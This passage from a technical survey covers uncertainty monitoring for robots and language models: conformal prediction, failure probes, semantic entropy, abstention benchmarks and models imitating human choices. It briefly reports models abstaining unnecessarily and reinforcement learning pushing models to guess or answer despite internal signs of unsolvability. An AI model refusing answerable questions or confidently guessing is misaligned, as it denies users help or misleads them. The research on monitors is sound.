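Novelty can also invalidate the limit on false alarms. Successful runs with a new or crumpled towel were not exchangeable with Xu and colleagues' familiar runs, so thresholds set under familiar conditions sometimes stopped nearly all the successful runs. Exceeding such a threshold is evidence that a run is unusual, but it doesn't establish the probability that the run will fail.

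### KnowNo and questions about a plan

Conformal prediction can also produce a set of possible answers, and a robot can ask a person when the set contains more than one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in KnowNo, a system for robots whose plans come from a language model. If the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, it should ask which one.

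The language model writes four possible next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to all five. Calibration uses 400 scenarios in which a person has marked the correct option. The score for each scenario is one minus the probability the model gave to the correct option, and $\hat q$ is the conformal threshold for these scores. In a new scenario, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$.

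If $\hat q = 0.8$, KnowNo's set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.2. When the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.5 and the metal one 0.4, both are in the set, so the robot asks which to use. When the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl is in the set, and the robot uses it without asking. If the person always answers correctly, the robot can end up with a wrong plan only when the set leaves out the correct option, so the share of wrong plans is no higher than the share of sets that leave it out.

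Ren and colleagues wanted the guarantee to hold with 99% confidence for their actual calibration set, not only on average over possible sets. With 400 scenarios, their formula requires calibrating for an error rate of about 11% to limit wrong plans to 15%.

For multi-step tasks, KnowNo uses the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct option at any step. Like taking the highest score in a rollout, this allows one threshold to cover the whole sequence.

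The table gives results on two real robots. The target was 75% correct plans for sorting toy food and 85% for tasks in an office kitchen. The "running total" method adds options from most to least probable until their combined probability passes a fixed level. Ren and colleagues chose that level to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation.

| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Runs with a question |
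|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Food sorting | Running total | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Food sorting | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Running total | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer questions than the running-total method, but it still needed help in most runs. In the kitchen it completed only 76% of tasks because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, and the guarantee covers only the choice of plan. With GPT-3.5, an older and weaker language model biased towards the last two options, the rate of correct plans was still 87%, which kept errors within the limit, but the share of runs with a question rose to 86%.

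The guarantee is still an average over scenarios. If metal bowls are rare, the robot could put every one of them in the microwave without asking for help and still meet an 85% target. KnowNo also assumes that the text given to the language model describes every relevant object. If the robot's object detector misses a handwritten note on a lift, pressing the button could be the only option left, and the robot would press it without asking.

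### Adjusting the threshold during use

Conditions often change after calibration. Online conformal methods don't assume exchangeability and instead adjust the threshold after each observed error. One of them, quantile tracking, puts an interval of half-width $q_t$ around the imitator's predicted action. If the demonstrator's action falls outside the interval, $\text{err}_t$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The method then updates the half-width:

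$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \gamma(\text{err}_t - \alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.05, each error widens the interval by 0.045 and each correct prediction narrows it by 0.005. These changes cancel when one prediction in ten is wrong.

If errors never exceed $B$ and the step size $\gamma$ is constant, the share of wrong predictions over $T$ steps differs from the target rate $\alpha$ by at most $(B+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$, whatever the data are. With $B = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the bound is 0.021 after 1,000 steps but 0.21 after 100. If $\alpha = 0.1$, predictions during a robot's 100-step task could therefore be wrong 31% of the time without violating the guarantee.

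Updating the interval this way requires the demonstrator's action at every step, which a robot working alone doesn't have. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) update the interval only when the demonstrator provides an action, and divide the change by the probability of receiving one. An action that had a 20% chance of arriving counts five times as much as one that was certain to arrive. They prove a similar long-run guarantee, but it can hold only on average over which actions the robot sees, because the interval never changes if no actions arrive. They also acknowledge that robots normally run for a limited time.

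ConformalDAgger asks for help when its prediction interval becomes too wide. In a simulated task, the demonstrator changed where a cup should go after five rounds of training. The share of steps on which the demonstrator intervened then rose from about 20% to 60% with ConformalDAgger, but stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger, which relies on disagreement between models. When the placement changed, up to 40% of the demonstrator's actions fell outside ConformalDAgger's intervals, compared with 100% for EnsembleDAgger's. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's imitator was closer to the demonstrator's new behavior than EnsembleDAgger's was.

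On a real robot that wiped a whiteboard, ConformalDAgger asked for help more often when the demonstrator switched from straight strokes to zigzags, and it learned a clearer zigzag. The comparison with EnsembleDAgger is weaker in this experiment because EnsembleDAgger's ensemble was three samples from a single diffusion policy. Differences between such samples mostly reflect variation in the demonstrators' behavior and would not reveal a later change in the demonstrator's strategy.

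Zhao and colleagues found that ConformalDAgger did only about as well as EnsembleDAgger when the robot started from a new position. This is probably because the interval's width depends on how well the imitator predicted recent corrections, not on the current input. An obstacle the robot has never seen leaves the interval unchanged until the demonstrator reacts to it. ConformalDAgger is therefore better suited to following a demonstrator whose preferences change than to warning about the first novel input.

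### VLA-TuG and limits on both kinds of error

When recorded failures are available, a designer can try to limit both false alarms and misses. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with VLA-TuG, which, like SAFE, uses a probe on the features of a vision-language-action model.

At each decision, the probe averages the model's features separately for two cameras and the instruction, then feeds them into a small recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier steps. The network outputs a failure score and predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming. The probe takes 0.12 milliseconds per decision on a graphics card, compared with 54 milliseconds for the policy.

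VLA-TuG labels only the steps of a failed run up to the start of the failure and excludes later steps from training, whereas SAFE's labels cover the whole run. Podolinsky and colleagues reason that a probe trained on the later steps learns what a failed run looks like rather than what comes before the failure. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model, to find the start of each failure from video, at a cost of about one cent per failed run, and released 3,180 annotated simulated runs.

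The researchers measured early warning as the share of failures that raised an alarm at or before the moment the failure began, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A score unrelated to failure would get about 20% or less. On familiar tasks, VLA-TuG and a Mahalanobis score that compares distances to successful and failed runs did about equally well. When the researchers removed an entire skill from training, such as pushing a button, VLA-TuG reached 39% on that skill, SAFE's recurrent version 30% and the Mahalanobis score 16%. VLA-TuG's network fell to 22% with SAFE's labels, so the choice of labels mattered. On new tasks that used familiar skills, VLA-TuG had no advantage over SAFE.

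The threshold comes from *Learn then Test* (2021), a general method for controlling risks, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines as average losses of the designer's choosing. Here the two risks are the false-alarm rate and the share of failures without an early alarm. The procedure has four steps:

1. List 181 candidate thresholds.
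2. For each, count the false alarms among successful calibration runs and the failures without an early alarm. Compute how probable such low counts would be if the true rates were exactly at their limits, and keep the larger of the two probabilities.
3. Accept a threshold only if this probability is very small. Because the procedure searches from 40 starting points and allows a total error probability of 10%, the cut-off is $0.1/40 = 0.0025$.
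4. Use the accepted threshold that catches the most failures early. If none passes, report that the probe can't meet the targets.

With at least 90% probability, every accepted threshold meets both targets on runs exchangeable with the calibration runs.

This certainty requires a lot of data. The calibration sets contained 66 to 90 successful runs. If the true false-alarm rate is 10%, the probability of no false alarms in 66 runs is $0.9^{66}$, or about 0.001, which is low enough to pass. The probability of at most one is about 0.008, which is too high. Even with 90 runs, a threshold passes only if it causes at most one false alarm.

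Podolinsky and colleagues trained and calibrated the probe 14 times on a simulated benchmark with 218 tasks, holding out different tasks, combinations of familiar elements or skills. The next table shows how often the targets were met on the held-out tasks. "Certified" is the number of repetitions in which the procedure accepted a threshold, and the two columns after it count only those repetitions. The last two columns cover all 14 repetitions and use ordinary conformal thresholds.

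| False-alarm limit | Early-detection target | Certified | False-alarm limit held | Detection target held | Limit held, constant threshold | Limit held, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | – | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 21% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 0% | 7% |
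| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Podolinsky and colleagues summarize the false-alarm results as 40% to 86% for their method and 0 to 21% for the baselines. The first range covers only the constant threshold at limits of 15% and above. It omits the band's 29% and all results at the 10% limit, where ordinary thresholds did best and Learn then Test certified nothing. The comparison also counts only certified repetitions for their method but all repetitions for the baselines. At the 20% limit, the counts are 5 of 7 and 3 of 14, respectively.

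Much of the remaining advantage seems to come from a wider safety margin. On held-out tasks, Learn then Test with a 20% limit produced false alarms in 15.5% of successful runs and caught 37.0% of failures early. The constant threshold with a 10% limit had almost the same results, 15.6% and 35.3%. A designer who expects conditions to change could get similar results by setting an ordinary threshold more strictly, but without the formal limit on misses in familiar conditions.

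On familiar tasks, both of Learn then Test's targets held in every certified repetition, while the constant threshold met its false-alarm limit in 57% to 71% of repetitions. The constant threshold's result is consistent with the conformal proof, which bounds only the average false-alarm rate. With a 20% limit, that average was 19.2%.

The detection targets were modest but often failed to hold on held-out tasks. A 35% target allows 65% of failures to begin without an alarm. At that setting, the probe caught 58% of failures early on familiar tasks but only 37% on held-out tasks. The target held most often when the false-alarm limit was 50%. It held in 90% of certified repetitions at that limit, but 59% of successful runs on held-out tasks raised an alarm.

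Limits on both errors also give a lower bound on the probability that an alarm is correct. If a share $\pi$ of runs fail, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ and the probe catches at least a share $\beta$ of failures, the bound is

$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.35$, the guaranteed minimum share of correct alarms was about 71% in the study, where more than half of the runs failed. For a robot that fails in 5% of runs, the same limits guarantee only that at least 8% of alarms are correct.

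Podolinsky and colleagues also ran eight tasks on a real robot, but each calibration set had only 12 to 14 successful runs. These were too few for Learn then Test to certify useful targets, so they tested the joint guarantee only in simulation.

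## Language models: unusual text, inconsistent answers and abstention

After pretraining, a language model is a fairly pure imitator of the people who wrote its training text, so it should repeat their common mistakes about as often as they do.

Developers then train the model further, usually in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning is still imitation, but of a much smaller set of example conversations. Preference training raises the probability of replies that raters like. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises the probability of any text that leads to an answer a program marks correct, such as the result of a math problem. The last two stages no longer train the model to match what a person would write, so text that looks unlike human writing isn't necessarily a fault.

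A text monitor can check for input novelty (the prompt is unlike the training text), action deviation (the output is unlike what a person would write) or task failure (the answer is wrong). Each can occur without the others. A model that claims people use only 10% of their brains is wrong, but it is making a common human error. A proof in 10,000 tiny steps can be correct even though no person would write it. A question full of slang and spelling mistakes may be unlike most of the training text and still get an ordinary, correct answer.

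### Perplexity as a novelty score

Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text. For an output of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ in response to an input $x$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. The perplexity of a prompt is a density score, so it can be low for unfamiliar text that is simple or repetitive, much as flows give plain images a high density. The perplexity of the model's own output measures the model's confidence in text it generated, so using it to test for action deviation is circular.

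Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested output perplexity on a model they trained to summarize BBC news articles, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They gave the model articles from other publishers, stories from Reddit, forum discussions and chat conversations, and measured how well each score separated these from new BBC articles.

As an alternative, they used the model's embeddings. They averaged the final-layer features over all the tokens of a text and computed the squared Mahalanobis distance from the training texts, $\text{MD}$. They then subtracted the distance $\text{MD}_0$ from a broad collection of web text:

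$$\text{RMD} = \text{MD} - \text{MD}_0.$$

A negative value means the text is closer to the BBC articles than to general web text. A squared Mahalanobis distance is a normal distribution's log density up to sign, scale and a constant, so this relative distance is a likelihood ratio computed on features. The table gives AUROCs.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publications | Reddit stories | Forums | Chats |
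|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Input distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Relative input distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Relative output distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

The model was usually more confident about articles from CNN and the Daily Mail than about new BBC articles. It often summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that is useless as a summary but probably has low perplexity.

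The distances failed on one type of text, legal texts. Ren and colleagues also trained a model to translate news from English to French, and no score separated legal texts from the model's familiar inputs with an AUROC above 0.511. The legal texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test collection. But the model translated them well, so failing to detect them did little harm.

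### Selective generation

In selective generation, a system shows its output only when it predicts high quality. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs of summaries that the ratings and the score put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Score | BBC articles | All four rated collections |
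|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Relative output distance | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Both combined | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Separate fact-checking model | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The combined score adds the percentile ranks, so a summary at the 80th percentile for perplexity and the 30th for distance scores 110. It did better than either score alone on all four collections together, but on BBC articles the distance had almost no relation to quality, and adding it to perplexity didn't help. Much of the overall gain may therefore come from recognizing which collection a text belongs to, as happened with Keller and colleagues' robot tasks. Perplexity was weak on the chats instead, where its correlation with quality fell to 0.07.

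These models each had one narrow task and a known set of training texts. It is harder to define unusual text for a chat model trained on much of the public web. Its developer also may not publish the training data, which a monitor would need to measure how far new text is from it.

### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. Counting different wordings would be misleading, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings instead. Their method has three steps:

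1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten, with different random seeds.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model judges this.
3. Estimate the probability $p_c$ of each group and compute the entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$.

The simplest version takes $p_c$ to be the group's share of the answers, so it works even when the developer doesn't reveal token probabilities. Suppose a model answers ten times which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Six answers say KRAS G12C, which is correct, three say KRAS G12D, and one names an unrelated protein. The semantic entropy is

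$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

If all ten answers had the same meaning, the entropy would be 0. If all ten had different meanings, it would be $\ln 10$, or 2.30. An entropy based on exact wording would also be 2.30 for ten differently worded versions of one answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from 2023 and five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and simple math. It separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.698. A probe trained on the model's features reached 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different set than its test questions.

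The method detects what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. If the model answers KRAS G12D all ten times, the entropy is 0 and the monitor raises no alarm, even if that answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give common misconceptions in the training data as one cause of consistent errors. The method is therefore weakest at detecting errors that the model has learned from people.

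The method can also raise false alarms. If someone asks for the name of any European capital, ten correct answers may name several cities. The score doesn't distinguish this harmless variety from a lack of knowledge, just as action-chunk entropy doesn't distinguish a demonstrator's free choice from missing data. Grouping the answers causes other mistakes. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted two meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

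### Conformal abstention

Semantic entropy still needs a threshold. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, set one for a similar score. The model gives its most probable answer, samples ten more at random, and judges how many of the ten match the first. If the number of matches is below the threshold $\lambda$, the system abstains.

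To choose $\lambda$, they use $n$ calibration questions with known answers. Let $L_n(\lambda)$ be the share of these questions on which the system answers and is wrong. The threshold is the lowest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}L_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 99 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, the system may give at most nine wrong answers. The extra $1/(n+1)$ covers the worst case, in which the answer to the next question is a tenth error. If that question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the system has at most a 10% chance of answering it wrongly, averaged over possible calibration sets.

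The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions. A system that abstains on 80% of questions and answers 10% wrongly can meet a 10% limit, although half of its answers are wrong. The guarantee also doesn't carry over from trivia to medical questions, because the two kinds aren't exchangeable.

The calibration counts errors that the model makes consistently, but the score can't distinguish them from consistent correct answers. Suppose all ten samples match a wrong first answer on 12% of questions. Then no threshold that accepts unanimous answers can meet a 10% error limit, so the system has to abstain on every question, including those it would have answered correctly.

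Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues asked Gemini Pro when a person could have visited a place, given a list of the person's other activities that day. They set a 10% limit on wrong answers and used 3,200 calibration questions. When the decision to abstain was based on a count of matching answers, the model answered 6.5% of questions wrongly and abstained on 11.2%. With a score based on the answer's probability, it answered 8.4% wrongly and abstained on 21.9%. The two scores did about equally well on trivia questions with short answers.

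Even these error rates depend on an automatic rule for deciding whether an answer is right. In a manual check of 100 answers, a common measure of shared words was wrong about 45, while the language model's similarity ratings were wrong about four. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used the similarity ratings and calculated that the true error rate could be up to about 5 percentage points higher than the measured one.

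### Whether current models abstain when they should

Chat models can also abstain without a separate monitor, by replying that they don't know or that a question has no answer. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested this with eight recent models at high reasoning effort. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on findings from Arctic research. Each question had two versions, both with an option to abstain. One version included the correct answer and three wrong ones. The other replaced the correct answer with a fourth wrong one, so a model should abstain.

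When the correct answer was present, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol abstained in 0.0% and 0.2% of responses. Two Gemini models abstained in about 6%, three Claude models in 36% to 49%, and OpenAI's Astra in 63%. Removing the correct answer raised these rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, averaging 5.05. The increase was statistically significant only for Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points). Sol and Terra still chose a wrong answer at least 89% of the time when no answer was correct.

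If abstention is treated as an alarm for a missing answer, its balanced accuracy is 0.5 plus half of this increase, or about 0.53 on average and about 0.56 for Astra. A model that abstains often isn't necessarily good at recognizing when it should.

This test is probably too harsh on cautious models. A model can tell that the correct answer is missing only if it knows the answer or can rule out every option, and these questions concern obscure findings. If it doesn't know, abstaining is sensible in both versions, but Wilcox and colleagues count it as an error when the answer is present. Astra's overall results imply that when it answered and the correct option was available, it was right roughly nine times in ten, which suggests that it abstained because it didn't know the answer. The labels may also contain errors, because language models, not people, checked that the source papers contradicted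 each wrong option.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests whether models abstain when asked about things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names to invent more than 60,000 terms and entities, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those that didn't appear in 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They counted any information a model gave about them as an error. Six small open models made errors on 16.2% of questions about whether such a thing existed, but on 33.4% of questions about what it meant. So a model may recognize that a term is unfamiliar when asked directly, but still invent a definition when the question implies that the term exists.

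The six models' error rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 to 73.3% for Gemma 3. But models that abstained more on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low error rate may partly reflect a general tendency to abstain.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) uses questions about web pages newer than the models' training data. Without search, the models denied the question's premise in 32.4% of their responses. Such a denial is a mistake if the event happened, even though it may look cautious. The test also shows how hard it is to be sure that a question is unanswerable. GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% for accuracy on these questions, although every page was newer than its stated training cut-off.

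### Reasoning training and abstention

Several of these tests follow *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which combined 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, a false premise or an answer that had changed since training. Others depended on opinion, were unclear or lacked a necessary fact. For example, nobody can calculate a dog's dose of a drug prescribed in milligrams per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight.

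Most labels for when to abstain came from the original datasets. For three sets of math and science problems, Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable versions by deleting everything before the final question. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models that are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the comparison between training methods is still informative. They compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models those two were built from. Reasoning training lowered the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained by 24% on average, even in math and science. The reasoning models often made up the missing information, and they expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers.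 For one of them, a longer reasoning budget made answers more accurate but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

The researchers also tested one model after each stage of its training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing information. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then made abstention worse. The researchers suspect the reward caused this. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know".

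Reasoning training doesn't always produce a model that answers everything, since Astra and the Claude models abstained often at high reasoning effort. Wilcox and colleagues didn't test the same models at low effort, so we can't tell from their results whether reasoning helped or hurt. Earlier models also differed by developer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests answers based on supplied documents, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained unnecessarily on 25.9% of questions and GPT-5 on 6.5%.

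A model may sometimes detect that it should abstain but answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal activity of reasoning models reflects whether a problem is solvable, even when their answers don't. A monitor could read such a signal with a probe, but like the failure probes for robots, it would have difficulty with new kinds of problem.

Developers can also change the reward. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards appropriate abstention, and reports better results on unanswerable questions, including on two benchmarks not used in training. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) gives the model a reward $c$ for abstaining, tests values from 0.2 to 0.8, and indicates the value in a sentence in the prompt. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that maximizes its reward should answer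 only when its chance of being right is above $c$. A user could then ask for more caution on a medical question than on a trivia question by setting a higher $c$. But the model can follow this rule only if it can estimate its chance of being right, and a higher $c$ gives it no new information about that chance.

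## Models that predict what people would choose

Some imitators are built only to act as people do. If a novice chess player would lose their queen in a certain position, a model of novices should lose it too. Researchers can then measure action deviation, meaning actions people would rarely or never take on a given input, by watching people or asking them what they would do.

Measuring directly how often people choose an action requires observing many people in the same situation. If 300 players have faced a chess position and none made the imitator's move, we can be 95% confident that players choose it less than about 1% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 players, and few positions have been reached that often.

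### Chess moves at a given skill

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human chess moves. Each network was trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in a different 100-point rating band, from the 1100s to the 1900s (the site's average rating was 1525). The usual score is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in new games where the network's most probable move is the one the player made.

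The strongest version of Maia matched 53% of human players' moves, while Stockfish, a leading chess engine, matched 33% to 41%. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish searched made it weaker but didn't make it play more like weak human players.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one, trained on 169 million games, that takes both players' ratings as input. The table shows move-matching accuracy by player rating. Leela is another strong engine.

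| Model | Up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Above 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |

The 1100 network gradually got worse outside its own population, until it predicted the strongest players' moves less well than Leela did. On a separate test set, the typical probability it gave to the move actually played fell from about 20% for the weakest group to 17% for the strongest. Measuring these declines requires knowing which moves the players made.

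*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% for the newer Maia-3 and 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same positions. Part of the gap may come from the test, which used fast "blitz" games like those Maia-3 was trained on, while Maia-2 was trained on slower games. Maia-3 also uses earlier positions in the game.

No model can reach 100% accuracy, because even the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position. Accuracy can also penalize faithful imitation. If 60% of players choose one move and 40% another, a model that always plays the first matches 60% of moves, while a model that plays each as often as people do matches only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$. Log loss avoids this problem, since its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the players'. But any average can hide rare deviations. A very strange move in one position out of a thousand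 lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Human-like moves also don't require human-like knowledge. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions where Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. Simple probes of the network's internal activity detected whether each of 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, was present, with about 96% accuracy at every rating setting. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14% to 83%.

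Tang and colleagues found that the network's overall evaluation of a position was easier to read at higher rating settings, so some of what it represents does change with the rating. Still, a network that plays like a novice seems to retain much of what a novice would overlook. Its success at imitating novices in ordinary positions is therefore weak evidence that it would make their mistakes in unusual ones.

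### Centaur and psychology experiments

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of imitation to many tasks at once. The Centaur model is a version of the language model Llama, fine-tuned on more than 10 million decisions that 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments, according to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Its input is a written version of an experiment, which gives the instructions and then what one participant saw and chose.

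The main score is the negative log-likelihood of people's actual choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports an average of 0.51 for Centaur on the two-step task, in which a first choice affects which options come next. That corresponds to a typical probability of 60% for the choice the person made. Guessing between two options would score 0.69, which corresponds to 50%.

Cognitive models are usually small sets of equations written for one kind of task. Centaur predicted choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments, as the critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* notes. It also outperformed them on participants and tasks left out of its training.

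Predicting someone's next choice is easier than simulating a whole participant, because the model receives the person's real earlier choices. In a simulation, it receives its own earlier choices instead, so errors can compound. Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to simulate whole participants on the two-step task. Some people plan ahead in this task, while others mostly repeat choices that were rewarded, and the simulated participants showed a similar mix of the two strategies.

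### Changing or removing the instructions

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions at all. They chose the four tasks on which it fitted people best. In one, participants learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens, pressing one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. Liu and Ding altered the text in three ways:

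- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and did.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J", whatever the rest of the text said.

Centaur's fit to the human choices got significantly worse in every case. It still predicted the choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or was given the misleading order. When it was given only the choices, it beat them on two.

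Centaur can't have been following the misleading instruction closely. If people press J half the time and a model gives J a probability of 99%, its log loss is about 2.3, far worse than guessing. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat or alternate their answers. They also cite an earlier test in which Centaur still far outperformed cognitive models after Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions.

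That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Liu and Ding didn't ask anyone to do the task under the misleading instructions, so all the human choices came from people who had read the original ones. The order was to press J, but the record showed the participant pressing other keys, so a person asked to predict the next choice would reasonably trust the record over the order. The results with choices alone are more damaging, because they show that a model can beat a cognitive model without any description of the task. Binz and colleagues published their work before Liu and Ding's test, so it doesn't address this criticism.

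*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues more broadly that Centaur models behavior but not cognition, and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. If so, a good fit to past experiments gives little indication of what Centaur will do when a new instruction changes the regularity.

### Why a monitor could miss the change

Suppose a researcher simulates the garden task with an added sentence that swaps the keys for planting and rejecting. People who read it would swap their key presses. If Centaur instead chooses keys as before, each key press still looks like an ordinary response.

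As with the note on the lift, most of the usual signals give no warning. Entropy, including semantic entropy, doesn't rise. Models fine-tuned on the same experiments may all ignore the sentence and so still agree with each other. A novelty score averaged over the whole text barely changes. A score for the instructions alone might detect the sentence, but it could also flag harmless rewording.

Comparing the output with existing human data would be misleading. Those participants used the original keys, so the model would appear to match people well because it had not responded to the change.

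A designer could turn Liu and Ding's method into a check that needs no new human data by running the model with and without the added sentence. If the model's probabilities hardly change, the sentence has little effect on its choices. But people ignore some sentences too, and the check can't show whether they would ignore this one. Liu and Ding used their alterations to evaluate Centaur, not to flag individual inputs, so their results don't show how many errors the check would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

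### How many people a language model is worth

Researchers also use language models as simulated survey respondents. They usually describe a person's age, politics, education and so on in the prompt and ask the question, without training the model on the survey. They repeat this with many descriptions and compare the average answer with that of real people.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, put an interval around the simulated average that should contain the human one. In its simplest form the interval is

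$$\bar y_k \pm z\,s_k\sqrt{\frac{C}{k}},$$

where $\bar y_k$ and $s_k$ are the average and standard deviation of $k$ simulated answers, $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval, and $C$ is a widening factor greater than 1.

Simulating more answers makes the interval narrower but doesn't correct the model's bias. Suppose 40% of students can solve a math problem, but the simulated students solve it 60% of the time. With $C = 2$ and 40 simulated answers, a typical interval runs from 38% to 82% and contains the true rate. With 1,000 answers, it runs from about 56% to 64% and excludes the true rate.

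Huang and colleagues therefore use human answers to other questions to choose $k$:

1. Collect calibration questions that real people have already answered.
2. Simulate answers to the same questions and compute the interval for each value of $k$.
3. For each $k$, find the share of questions whose human average falls outside the interval.
4. Use the largest $k$ before this share first exceeds $\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate.

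The limit is $\alpha/2$ because the human averages come from samples and differ slightly from the true averages. When an interval lies entirely above the true average, the sample average is below the true average about half the time, and therefore also outside the interval. The observed share of misses is therefore at least about half of the true share.

If the model's answers are often far from people's on the calibration questions, the procedure selects a small $k$ and the interval is wide. Small human samples also limit how narrow the interval can be. If only 100 people answered each question, their averages are too noisy to confirm that the model is more accurate than a survey of roughly that size.

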